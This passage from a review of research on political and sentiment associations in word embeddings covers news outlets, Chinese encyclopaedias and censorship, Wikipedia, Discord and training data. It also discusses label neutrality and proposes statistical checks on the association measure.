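To see what kind of negative words were involved, they repeated the earlier antonym-pair test using only the 357 pairs whose words the Harvard General Inquirer labels as positive or negative. In left-leaning outlets, the negative words that aligned best with conservatives included *dishonest*, *hostile*, *unfit* and *nasty*. In right-leaning outlets, those that aligned best with liberals included *incompetent*, *insane*, *crooked* and *wicked*, which, like the words for conservatives, describe bad character rather than suffering.

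One left-leaning outlet strongly associated *illegal* with conservatives. Its journalists may often have written about conservatives breaking the law, or they may have reported or quoted conservatives' opposition to illegal immigration. Rozado and al-Gharbi could not tell which, and they advise against reading much into any single word. *Crooked* could raise the same problem for liberals, since Trump nicknamed Hillary Clinton "Crooked Hillary".

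The program cannot distinguish these cases. The version of word2vec they used predicts a word from the average of its neighbours and ignores their order. To respect copyright, they shuffled the words within windows of ten before releasing the articles, and embeddings trained on the shuffled text gave similar results. The program learns the same thing from "Democrats accuse Republicans of fraud" as from "Republicans accuse Democrats of fraud", because it uses only how often each side's names occur near *fraud*.

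### Trends since 1975

To study longer-term change, Rozado and al-Gharbi trained embeddings on five-year intervals and used the three axes whose words were already common in the 1970s: ideological labels, party names and presidents. In left-leaning outlets, positive words became more associated with the liberal side on all three axes, with p-values of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.023.

Articles from right-leaning outlets were available online only from 1996. They showed no significant trend on two of the three axes (p = 0.55 and 0.40). On the third, Republicans became more closely associated with positive words and Democrats with negative ones, but the trend was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

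These null results are weak evidence that right-leaning outlets stayed the same. The right-leaning series has only five intervals, compared with nine for the left-leaning series. With five points, the linear correlation with time has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.67 for nine points. A steady but moderate change in right-leaning outlets would easily have gone unnoticed.

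Comparing each outlet with itself across just two periods, 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, avoids part of this problem. Left-leaning outlets became significantly more partisan about the parties and public figures, and right-leaning outlets did so about senators. When Rozado and al-Gharbi combined the tests for all axes, the change was significant on both sides, though much more clearly on the left (p < 0.000001) than on the right (p = 0.023).

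The set of outlets in the long series also changes over time, since fewer of them have old articles online. More partisan outlets may have joined the series later. A fixed set of 11 outlets with articles since at least 2000 still showed mild evidence of a trend on the left, and the results for the right were inconclusive.

According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines also grew more negative after 2000 in both left- and right-leaning outlets, and those in right-leaning outlets were more negative on average. A flat political trend in right-leaning outlets therefore does not mean that their language stayed mild. Their negative words may have been spread over many targets.

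Rozado and al-Gharbi give two possible reasons for the change on the left, and the embeddings are consistent with either. The change began around the mid-1990s, when Fox News started. Fox may have drawn conservatives away from older media, which then catered to the more liberal audience that remained. Some political scientists also argue that Republicans moved further from the centre than Democrats did. If so, left-leaning journalists may have been responding to a real change in the party they covered.

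### Newswire text

The left-leaning outlets also look more partisan than the right-leaning ones in the main results. Part of the gap may come from news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters, whose texts lean mildly towards liberals on this measure. Newspapers of every leaning print agency reports, which the study counts as the newspaper's text.

Suppose that half of a right-leaning newspaper's text comes from agencies and would score 0.1, while the newspaper's own articles would score −0.3. The mixture might score about −0.1, making the newspaper look much less partisan than its own articles are. A left-leaning newspaper whose own articles would score 0.3 would get about 0.2 from the same mixture. Agency text would therefore pull right-leaning newspapers towards zero more than left-leaning ones. Rozado and al-Gharbi accept that this could account for the difference, so their study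 does not establish that left-leaning outlets are more partisan.

### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared two Chinese-language online encyclopaedias that, unlike American news outlets, operate under different political rules from each other. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Most people in mainland China instead use Baidu Baike, whose staff review every edit before publication. Contributors must register under their real names and may cite only state media on sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the protests of June 1989, the site returned an error.

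Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes it attractive to developers who need training text. Yang and Roberts used word2vec embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopaedia. As a benchmark, they added one trained on the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They then measured how close political concepts lie to two sets of positive and negative words. The first set reflects official propaganda, with synonyms of stability and prosperity as the positive words and synonyms of chaos and decline as the negative ones. The second is a general Chinese sentiment lexicon.

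The table gives effect sizes relative to Chinese Wikipedia. A negative number means that the concept has more negative associations than in Wikipedia.

| Concept | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, general lexicon | *People's Daily*, general lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.97 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.91 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
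| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

Most of the differences are in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, and those for the Communist Party and its heroes are very large. The results also depend on the choice of sentiment words. *Freedom* and related words are much closer to words about chaos and decline in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but the general lexicon shows no difference.

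Denounced figures, such as dissidents, are the main exception. They score more favourably in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia when the general lexicon is used. Yang and Roberts think that censorship left too little text about these people for the program to learn much. Of 18 such figures, 12 had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia is far smaller. An association score can therefore be similar for a person who is praised and a person who is rarely mentioned.

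They also tested whether the differences carry over into an application. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines as positive, negative or neutral. They trained all their sentiment classifiers on these headlines, but some classifiers used word vectors from Baidu Baike and others used vectors from Wikipedia. They then ran the classifiers on about 12,600 other headlines that contained the political words.

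Overall accuracy was almost the same with both sets of vectors, but the errors differed. The best type of classifier, a small neural network, got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. Classifiers using Baidu Baike's vectors gave more negative ratings to headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action, and more positive ratings to headlines about figures the party praises. In one headline, Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A classifier using Baidu Baike's vectors rated it negative, while human readers and the matching classifier using Wikipedia's vectors rated it positive.

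The differences were small in the neural network and larger in the simplest classifier. For headlines about freedom, the estimated gaps were 0.04 and 0.13 respectively. For headlines about the Communist Party, where the embeddings had differed most, no classifier showed a clear gap. So associations in an embedding can affect an application that uses it, but the size of an association is a poor predictor of the size of its effect.

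Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopaedias also have different editors, who know different things and write about different topics. Censorship shapes some of these differences, since it influences who becomes an editor and what editors have been able to read.

### Wikipedia and OpenAI's embedding model

Many language models are trained partly on English Wikipedia. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2024) examined how Wikipedia articles use 1,628 political terms, mostly names. He used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to classify up to 200 paragraphs per term by whether they used the term positively, negatively or neutrally.

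He found a mild to moderate tendency towards more negative sentiment for people on the right. This tendency appeared for American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for the prime ministers of several Western countries. There was almost no difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks. This method rates the sentiment towards each name in the context of its sentence, which word2vec cannot do. But it depends on ratings from a language model that was probably trained on Wikipedia and may have political leanings.

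Rozado then trained word2vec on all of English Wikipedia. In most categories, left-leaning names were closer to the positive words of the AFINN lexicon and right-leaning names to the negative ones. He compared these associations with those in text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI embedding model, and found a mild to moderate correlation. He concludes from this that Wikipedia's slant is probably carrying over into OpenAI's systems.

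The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. Newspapers, books and social media describe the same politicians, and any of them could have shaped both Wikipedia and OpenAI's model. Rozado acknowledges that a hidden common cause is possible. In his 2020 study, embeddings trained on quite different texts often gave similar results, which shows how easily such agreement arises. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns passages into vectors, is also a separate product from ChatGPT, so its associations are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

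A second English encyclopaedia with a different slant would allow a comparison like the Chinese one. The AI-written Grokipedia may be a candidate, as it draws on more right-leaning news sources, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*. However, some of its content is copied from Wikipedia, which would weaken the contrast.

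### Political communities on Discord

Discord is a chat platform that leaves most moderation to the people who run each group, or server. For *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues (2025) collected messages from 81 political servers. Seven were aligned with the Republicans and nine with the Democrats, judging by their names and descriptions, and each set of servers had a little over half a million user messages.

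They trained separate word2vec embeddings for the two sides in three periods: before Joe Biden withdrew in July 2024, the first two months of Kamala Harris's candidacy, and the weeks around the vote. Because this left little text for each embedding, they started all of them from the same ready-made vectors rather than random numbers. They scored each political word by its similarity to positive and negative words, using a variant of WEAT.

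Many of the associations follow party lines. *Feminism* had mostly negative associations on Republican servers, where words about the market and the economy had more positive associations than on Democratic servers. Words about gay rights had more positive associations on Democratic servers. *Inflation* had positive associations on Democratic servers while Biden was the candidate and negative ones after Harris replaced him. The two sides differed less on the names of candidates and parties. Biden's name had more negative associations on Democratic servers while he was still running, when many in his own party wanted him to step down.

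The scores for single words are fragile. For most words, Buzelin and colleagues used only three positive and three negative reference words, chosen separately for each topic. The formula divides the difference between the two sets by the spread of all six similarities, so if the similarities within each set are nearly equal, even a tiny difference between the sets gives a score close to the maximum of 2. The shared starting vectors may also make the two sides look more alike than they are, because a word that seldom occurs on a server stays near its starting position.

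### The training text as a cause

The training text can determine the direction of the association. Rozado and al-Gharbi used the same program, settings and test words for every outlet, yet the sign reversed between left- and right-leaning outlets. A quirk of word2vec or the favourable everyday meaning of *liberal* would have affected all the outlets. The positive association with liberals in the ready-made embeddings therefore probably reflects their mixture of sources, and is not a fixed property of the method.

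Training texts also differ in how often a name occurs. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on social media posts from different American metropolitan areas. WEAT scores for names typical of Black Americans strongly correlated with measures of racial hostility in each area, but name frequency accounted for the correlation. News outlets also differ in how often they name each politician, so part of the difference between their embeddings may come from frequency rather than tone. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, likewise warn that embeddings have representation problems that affect their use in studying social bias in the news.

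For current language models, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control part of the training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow up the work on Baidu Baike with six studies. They document state-coordinated media in open training data, run pretraining experiments and audit commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media already influences the output of large language models through their training data. The pretraining experiments avoid the main weakness of the Wikipedia report, which relied only on a correlation.

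In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three families of open models and used language models to classify them by political leaning. In the data for initial training, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two datasets for later fine-tuning, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5. On average, only about 5% of the documents for initial training leaned either way. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both of its validation tests, so the true ratios may be higher.

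Ceron and colleagues found that, across eight policy issues such as migration and the welfare state, the positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with the models' answers. Most models already showed this correlation before fine-tuning. But the correlation was calculated across issues, and the different training datasets contained very similar positions on them. Ceron and colleagues could therefore learn little about whether a model trained on data with different political positions would answer differently, which the comparison of news outlets tests. They also measured support for policies, and a text can support liberal policies without describing liberals positively.

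None of these designs can distinguish slanted writing from accurate reporting. If a senator goes to prison for fraud, newspapers that report it accurately will print his name near *fraud* and *guilty*. An embedding trained on those articles will place his name near negative words, and so would one trained on articles that invented the same story.

Left- and right-leaning outlets cover the same country in the same years, so events alone cannot explain why their associations have opposite signs. The outlets must differ in which events they cover, whom they quote or how they word the story. But events can explain whatever the outlets have in common, including the mild lean of the centrist ones. A difference between two outlets also doesn't show which is closer to the facts, since one may exaggerate a scandal that the other ignores. Rozado and al-Gharbi point out that there is no record of the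 events from outside the news against which to check them.

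## Whether political labels can be neutral test words

The comparison of news outlets shows that the training text can reverse the link between political words and sentiment. It does not show how much of the link in any one embedding comes from the test words themselves. If *liberal* were a more favourable word than *conservative* for reasons unrelated to politics, positive words would lie nearer to *liberal* even in an embedding trained on even-handed text.

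A pair of political labels can be called neutral if the labels name groups without judging them, if people like both labels equally, or if a measure using them gives zero when the text treats both sides alike. An association test needs the third property. A pair can have one of these properties but lack another. People might dislike two insults equally, although both judge the groups they name. Two purely descriptive names could produce a nonzero result if one of them has a pleasant second meaning.

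Most of the evidence concerns static embeddings. Current embedding models can use context to tell a word's senses apart, but if a researcher enters only the word *liberal*, there is no context and the word is still ambiguous.

### Naming a group without judging it

To serve as a test word, a political label first has to pick out the right people. In *Political Vector Projector*, Webson built a political axis from two words, *conservative* and *liberal*, and projected the surnames of United States senators onto it. He compared their positions with DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from senators' votes. The correlation averaged 0.76 over 18 Congresses with a fastText embedding trained on *The New York Times*, and 0.79 over 15 Congresses with one trained on *The Washington Post*. Much of this correlation may come from the gap between the two parties, so it is better evidence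 that the labels separate the parties than that they rank senators within a party.

A word can identify a group correctly and still convey a judgment about it. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reporter who can call the leftmost wing of the Democratic Party "progressives" or "radicals". Both words refer to the same people, so they have the same denotation, but their connotations differ.

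Static embeddings mix a word's denotation with its connotation. To separate them, Webson and colleagues trained word2vec on speeches in Congress and on partisan news, then trained two small neural networks to convert each word's vector into one meant to keep only the denotation and another meant to keep only the connotation. During training, one classifier predicts the bill or policy topic from the denotation vector, and another predicts the speaker's party. The denotation network is trained so that the first classifier succeeds and the second does no better than chance. The connotation network is trained so that its vector predicts party but not topic. A further network is trained to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones, which keeps the method from discarding meaning.

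Because the news articles had no topic labels, the researchers instead used word2vec's task of predicting nearby words. Of the ten nearest neighbours of strongly partisan words, 66% shared the word's political leaning in the original news embedding, compared with 40% in the denotation vectors.

The separation was uneven for individual words. *Estate tax* and *death tax* are two names for the same tax. In one version trained on congressional text, the similarity of their connotations fell by 0.98 while the similarity of their denotations stayed the same, as it should. In another version, both changes went in the wrong direction for *undocumented workers* and *illegal aliens*, which moved apart in denotation and closer together in connotation.

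The method doesn't apply directly to *liberals* and *conservatives*, because these words refer to different people. The work also defines "connotation" by which party uses a word most, which doesn't show whether that party uses it to praise or to attack. The work is still relevant, because if conservatives write about "liberals" more often than liberals do, the vector for *liberals* mainly reflects what conservatives write.

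*Liberal* and *conservative* are reasonable choices by this first standard, since many people on each side use them to describe themselves. *Leftwinger*, *rightwinger*, *far left* and *far right* are more doubtful, because outsiders probably use them more often than members do. Rozado used both kinds of label.

### How Americans rate the labels

The polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they have a positive or negative impression of various political words. The overall results in the table come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 48 May Final Topline* (2019), and the party figures come from Pew's *Stark partisan divisions in Americans' views of 'socialism,' 'capitalism'*. All figures are percentages, and the party figures include independents who lean towards a party.

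| Word | Positive, 2011 | Negative, 2011 | Positive, 2019 | Negative, 2019 | Positive among Republicans, 2019 | Positive among Democrats, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 62 | 30 | 60 | 37 | 87 | 38 |
| Liberal | 50 | 39 | 55 | 43 | 23 | 81 |
| Progressive | 67 | 22 | 66 | 31 | 40 | 88 |
| Libertarian | 38 | 37 | 55 | 41 | 55 | 56 |

*Conservative* was more popular than *liberal* in both years, though the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 5. Pew switched from telephone to online interviews between the two surveys, which may explain part of the change. About 5,000 people rated each word in 2019, so the remaining gap is probably not due to chance.

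The embeddings in Rozado's study show the opposite pattern, with positive words nearer to liberals, so they don't simply reproduce how much the American public likes the two words.

The parties also differed sharply in 2019, despite the similar totals. In a group where a share d are Democrats and the rest Republicans, the party figures imply that the percentage who like *liberal* is 81d + 23(1 − d), and the percentage who like *conservative* is 38d + 87(1 − d). The two are equal when d is about 0.6. If writers' texts reflected their opinions as directly as survey answers do, a group of writers would favour *liberal* if more than about 60% of them were Democrats, and *conservative* if fewer were.

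The choice of label also matters. *Conservative* is more popular than *liberal* but less popular than *progressive*, so a researcher who replaces *liberal* with *progressive* changes which side has the more popular label. In a 2007 debate, Hillary Clinton said she would rather be called progressive than liberal. Rasmussen Reports' *Labels Matter* describes a poll taken shortly afterwards, in which only 20% of Americans considered "liberal" a positive description of a candidate and 39% considered it negative.

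That question was about candidates, while Pew asked about words. The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys, ask people to rate liberals and conservatives as groups from 0 to 100. Someone may like the word "liberal" and dislike the people who call themselves liberals, or the reverse, and a static embedding can't separate these attitudes.

### Double meanings

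The main objection to the labels is that they also have nonpolitical meanings. *Liberal* can mean generous or broad-minded, and *conservative* can mean cautious, as in "a conservative estimate". Doctors also call treatment without surgery conservative, which places the word near *pain* and *fracture*.

*Democratic* is a problematic test word because it evokes democracy, and Americans like the language of democracy. More in Common's *What Americans Think of Words like "Democracy" and "Authoritarianism" In These Times* reports a 2025 survey of more than 5,000 registered voters, who felt overwhelmingly positive about such civic words. For "freedom", positive answers exceeded negative ones by 87 percentage points. In one of Rozado's checks, positive words were also associated with *democracy*. Converting text to lower case, as Rozado and al-Gharbi did for their news outlets, makes the problem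 worse because the party's name and the ordinary adjective become the same word.

The antonyms that best match the political axis give some support to the objection. Of the 17 different words Rozado names at the conservative end, four (*narrowminded*, *intolerant*, *stingy* and *prejudiced*) are opposites of ordinary meanings of *liberal*. *Regressive* is the opposite of *progressive*, and *undemocratic* recalls the name of the Democratic Party. *Broad-minded*, *generous* and *democratic* appear at the liberal end.

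Most of the other 11 words, such as *impolite*, *unprofessional*, *violent* and *unintelligent*, have no obvious connection to a second meaning of either label. None of the 17 relates to caution. Second meanings therefore explain some of the closest matches, but probably not the whole pattern.

One way the labels' other meanings could affect the overall correlation is by moving a limited set of words, such as *generous* and *tolerant*, to the liberal end while the rest of the lexicon shows no association. The General Inquirer has about 1,650 positive words once duplicates are removed, assuming that duplicates are equally common among positive and negative words. To produce a correlation of 0.2, about 380 of them would have to lie further towards the liberal end than every negative word, and *liberal* has far fewer synonyms than that.

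The ordinary meaning of *liberal* could also tilt the whole axis slightly towards pleasantness, which would shift every positive word a little. This possibility is harder to rule out. Rozado's axis from ugly to beautiful has a mean correlation of 0.81 with the WEAT words. Suppose the political axis has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with that direction and is otherwise unrelated to sentiment. If the test words are equally spread out along both directions, the political axis will have a correlation of about 0.25 × 0.81, or 0.2. That is roughly half of the 0.38 he found for personal ideology, even though the two directions would still be about 75 degrees apart.

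Using plural nouns is one way to limit the influence of nonpolitical meanings. *Liberals* and *conservatives* nearly always refer to people, while *liberal* and *conservative* can also describe a helping or an estimate. This works less well in fastText, which builds word vectors partly from spelling fragments. *Liberals* shares most of its fragments with *liberal*, and *Democrats* shares several with *democracy*.

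On the party axis, the two fastText embeddings favour Democrats more than the other five do, as expected if shared spelling mattered much. But the results as a whole suggest that spelling isn't the main cause. With the WEAT words, the mean correlation on this axis is 0.51 for the fastText embeddings and 0.18 for the others. The gap is just as large on the axis of presidential candidates, at 0.33 and −0.07, even though the names Obama and Clinton aren't spelled like *democracy*. On the axis of personal ideology, the fastText embeddings show a slightly weaker association than the others. Each figure is based on only 50 sentiment words.

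### How much of the objection remains

A pleasant second meaning of *liberal* cannot explain why the association changes sign between left- and right-leaning outlets. It also cannot explain why axes built from people's names rank the outlets in much the same order as the axis built from political labels.

The ordinary meanings of political labels can distort an outlet's score even when they don't affect the difference between outlets. An outlet's score can be treated as its political slant plus an offset from those ordinary meanings. Suppose the offset is 0.1 for both a left-leaning outlet that scores 0.3 and a right-leaning one that scores −0.2. Without the offset, they would score 0.2 and −0.3. The difference is still 0.5, but the right-leaning outlet is now further from zero. A researcher can therefore estimate the difference between outlets with some confidence, but cannot tell from the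 labels alone which outlet is more partisan or whether a centrist one leans left.

Even the difference is reliable only if the offset is about the same in every corpus. It may not be, since a newspaper with large recipe and business sections will print "liberal" and "conservative" in their nonpolitical senses more often than a political magazine does.

Names don't have these second meanings, so comparing name axes with label axes could show how large the offset is. In the seven ready-made embeddings, the axis of influential personalities gives nearly the same average result as the axis of personal ideology, which suggests a small offset. But the axis of presidential candidates shows almost no association. The lists of names differ too much from one another to provide a precise correction for the labels.

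The political meaning of *liberal* also varies by country. Australia's Liberal Party and Japan's Liberal Democratic Party are on the centre-right, while Canada's Liberal Party is on the centre-left. In much of Europe, a liberal is someone who favours free markets. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia or Common Crawl mix these uses, so an axis built from the labels measures American politics less accurately. The problem is smaller for embeddings trained on American newspapers, and smaller still for axes built from the names of American politicians.

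### Political words inside the sentiment lexicons

Test words can also appear in the sentiment lexicon. *Progressive*, the outlier that Rozado left out of his antonym chart, must be in the General Inquirer, since the chart was limited to words from that lexicon. The lexicon presumably marks it as positive, and Rozado probably included it in the main correlation as well.

The word *progressive* has a negligible direct effect on the correlation in a list of 3,623 words. However extreme it is, it counts only as the word nearest the liberal end, and one word in that position adds about 0.0005. In the 50-word WEAT list, one word could add about 0.035. Short lists therefore need checking word by word, while in long lists only large groups of political words matter.

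Politically slanted word groups are harder to spot than political labels. Some unpleasant words are also subjects that one party often discusses. The unpleasant words in WEAT, for example, include *poverty* and *jail*. If a party often promises to reduce poverty, its name will be near *poverty*, and the test will rate the party as less pleasant.

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, found that a Polish sentiment model rated politicians' names differently by party, so they recommend lexicons as an "ideologically neutral alternative". Their reasoning holds for a particular kind of error. A model trained on texts that people have rated can learn to treat a politician's name as negative in itself, while a lexicon that doesn't contain the name gives it no score.

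But lexicons also rest on human judgement. *Generic Embedding-Based Lexicons for Transparent and Reproducible Text Scoring* (2024) compares how their makers chose and checked the words. Experts picked the words of LIWC, a widely used commercial lexicon, by hand. Paid online workers rated the words of the NRC Emotion Lexicon. The makers of the Lexicoder Sentiment Dictionary merged three earlier lists and tested the result against 900 news articles that three people had rated. Political views could have affected any of these people's judgements, though there is less scope for that when judging a single word such as *cruel* than when judging a sentence about a politician.

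A lexicon may also suit one kind of text better than another. The same paper cites the point that *war* and *health* express more emotion in a private conversation than in a policy debate. Lexicons are neutral about names, as Plisiecki and colleagues want, but not about subjects. If one party's politicians talk more about war or crime, a lexicon will rate their speeches as more negative even when they are proposing solutions.

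The new lexicons in the 2024 paper would be a poor choice for testing embeddings. The author built them by taking a few positive and negative words and adding their nearest neighbors in two ready-made embeddings, GloVe trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and fastText trained on Common Crawl. Rozado tested embeddings of both kinds. If an embedding places a political word near negative words, that word may end up in the negative list, and testing the same embedding with that list would partly reproduce the associations used to build it.

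### Choosing the words for the poles

Researchers have studied the choice of test words mostly for gender and race. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on bias measurement. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, while others took words from psychology, census data or dictionaries, or asked online workers for them. Some lists contained stereotypes that a researcher might want to measure. One list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, so a group that writers often describe as old would seem ugly by definition.

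To see how much the choice matters, they took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each list lay to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romances but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. A scholar comparing how negatively the two kinds of review portray women could therefore reach different answers with different lists. They found similar variation in the Google News embedding, one of the seven that Rozado used.

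Antoniak and Mimno also found that axes work less well when the two word lists are similar. They ranked the whole vocabulary along each axis and measured how far apart the two lists fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for career and family scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and white Americans, scored only 0.05, partly because *Harris* and *Robinson* were on both lists.

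This could also be a problem for politics, where opposites such as *liberal* and *conservative* already have similar vectors. In Webson's test with senators, however, the two labels were far enough apart to separate people by their votes. Other word lists can be checked in a similar way. *Anchoring race*, a 2026 article, compared names and other words as poles for race and checked them against human ratings. Names worked well, but African and European names gave more stable results than American ones.

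Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers say where their words come from, define the concept they are measuring, check the words for unwanted differences and compare several lists. A political study would therefore build separate axes from labels, party names and politicians, and report each result. Averaging the axes would hide disagreements, such as the one between presidential candidates and other well-known people.

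### Where zero lies

A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean equal treatment, even when the test words are well chosen. *Whose Centre Holds?* (Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus, 2026) tests this for race. Words unrelated to either pole of an axis are supposed to fall near its midpoint. The researchers built axes from African and European names and projected onto them 180 everyday words they had selected as racially neutral.

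In a fastText embedding of Wikipedia and news, which is also one of Rozado's seven, at least 99% of the everyday words fell on the European side. In embeddings of Google News and South African news, the words leaned the same way, but much less. Word frequency explained only a small part of the effect. The five people who rated the words for neutrality hardly agreed with one another, so the selection of words is a weak point, but it is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 99%.

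If political axes behave in the same way, the sign of a single word's projection is weak evidence of its political association. A word may fall on the liberal side of zero because nearly all words do. Rozado's rank correlation avoids this problem because moving every word the same distance along the axis doesn't change their order.

Differences in spread also affect correlations. When words vary more in their similarity to one pole than to the other, that pole has more influence on their positions along the axis. The pole with the greater spread was the more influential one in 87% of the comparisons that Ohamadike and colleagues made.

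In the four-word example at the start of this reference, the whole association comes from the conservative pole, although the overall correlation of 0.89 seems to link positive words with liberals and negative words with conservatives. Similarity to the conservative pole has a rank correlation of −0.89 with the sentiment labels, while similarity to the liberal pole has a rank correlation of 0. "Positive words are nearer to liberals" would therefore be a misleading summary. Reporting the correlation for each pole separately would show whether the same is true of real embeddings.

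A researcher could also look for the zero point by experiment. They could copy every article in a collection, swap *liberal* and *conservative* throughout the copies, and train an embedding on the originals and copies together. Both words would then appear in the same contexts, and the association should average zero over many training runs. If the researcher instead swapped the words only where they refer to politics, the combined text would treat both political sides alike, but phrases such as "a liberal helping" and "a conservative estimate" would stay unchanged. Any remaining association would be the offset caused by the words' ordinary meanings.

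Rozado found near-zero results for men's and women's first names, which makes a general fault in the procedure unlikely, but this doesn't establish what score would count as neutral for political terms.

### What should count as bias

Whether the association should be called a bias depends on what it is compared with. Antoniak and Mimno note that the meaning of "bias" ranges from a value-free term in statistics to a moral one in the social sciences, and that research on language technology mostly uses it to mean harmful prejudice.

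If any unequal association counts as bias, the embeddings are biased against conservatives, and also against old age, plain looks and poverty. Some of these results may depend on culture, and Rozado suggests that old age might not have negative associations where people revere the old. Anyone can apply this standard without first settling what conservatives are really like, but an accurate text can count as biased under it.

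Public opinion gives a different baseline from zero. Americans liked the word *conservative* slightly more than *liberal* in 2019, so an embedding that matched their views would lean slightly towards conservatives. Against that baseline, the lean towards liberals is larger than it is against zero, but it's impossible to say how much larger because percentage points in a survey don't convert into correlations. A drawback of this standard is that if most people disliked a religious minority, an embedding that reproduced the dislike would count as unbiased.

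Bias can also be defined as inaccuracy, so that an embedding is biased only if it links conservatives or liberals with bad qualities more than the facts justify. This is closest to what people usually mean when they accuse a newspaper of bias, and it is the hardest standard to apply. Researchers can compare an embedding's gender associations for occupations with the actual share of women in each job, but nobody has comparable figures for how generous or dishonest liberals and conservatives are, and any attempt to collect them would lead to disputes over definitions.

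Rozado would like separate names for real differences and harmful errors, and also for models that treat individuals alike and models that aim for equal results between groups. The second distinction matters for programs that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Critics have called some of these programs biased because they produce unequal results, even though they apply the same rules to everyone.

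Until such terms exist, "association" is a safer word than "bias" for the political links in embeddings. Rozado and al-Gharbi prefer it when the origin of a link is uncertain. A writer who states that equal association is the standard can defend using "bias", but the measurements don't show that the embeddings are unfair to conservatives in the everyday sense.

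## Statistical checks on the association measure

Even when the political and sentiment words are well chosen, the correlation between them could be misleading. It might be no larger than the correlation between any other two groups of words, reflect how often words occur, or fail to match what people think and what readers notice in a text. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from static embeddings and concerns race, gender or nationality, so applying it to political words requires care.

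### Significance with thousands of words

Rozado tested each correlation against zero, the value expected if positive words are no more associated with one pole than the other. He counted a result as significant if its p-value stayed below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold in proportion to the number of tests. He notes that many p-values are extremely small because the General Inquirer lexicon is so long.

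A statistically significant correlation in this test can be too small to matter. With n words, a correlation reaches p = 0.01 at about 2.58/√n, which is 0.043 for 3,623 words. At that level, the positive word lies nearer the liberal end than the negative word in only 52 or 53 of 100 pairs. If the correction for multiple tests covers 21 axes in seven embeddings, or 147 tests, the threshold rises only to about 0.066.

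The formula also assumes that each word is independent evidence. *Cruel*, *brutal* and *vicious* have similar vectors, so they fall in similar places on any axis. Once we know where one lies, the other two add little information. If the 3,623 words held only as much information as 300 independent ones, the threshold for p = 0.01 would be about 0.15, and with 100 it would be about 0.26. The five large general lexicons gave average correlations between 0.17 and 0.26 on two political axes. Those averages would pass the first threshold, but hardly any would pass the second.

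### Comparison with arbitrary axes

Zero may also be the wrong baseline for the association measure. Sentiment affects which words occur together, so positive and negative words tend to occupy somewhat different regions of an embedding, and almost any axis will separate them a little.

A rough calculation shows that far more than the expected 1% of random axes could pass the threshold for p = 0.01. Suppose the axis that best separates the General Inquirer's positive and negative words has a correlation of 0.7 with the labels, and the words are spread equally across all 300 dimensions. Any other axis then has a correlation of 0.7 times the cosine of its angle to the best one. For a random axis, that cosine is typically about 1/√300, or 0.058, which gives a correlation of about 0.04. About 29% of random axes would pass. If the words differed mainly along 50 dimensions, the typical correlation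 would be about 0.10, and two-thirds of random axes would pass.

Axes built from arbitrary words would give a fairer comparison. The procedure could run as follows.

1. List nouns for groups of people that have nothing to do with politics, such as *plumbers*, *cyclists* and *Canadians*.
2. Draw two sets from the list at random. Each set should have as many words as a political pole, with similar frequencies, and the two sets should be about as similar to each other as the political poles are.
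3. Build an axis from the two sets and correlate it with the same lexicon in the same embedding.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and find the share of arbitrary axes whose correlation, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as the political one. This share is the p-value.

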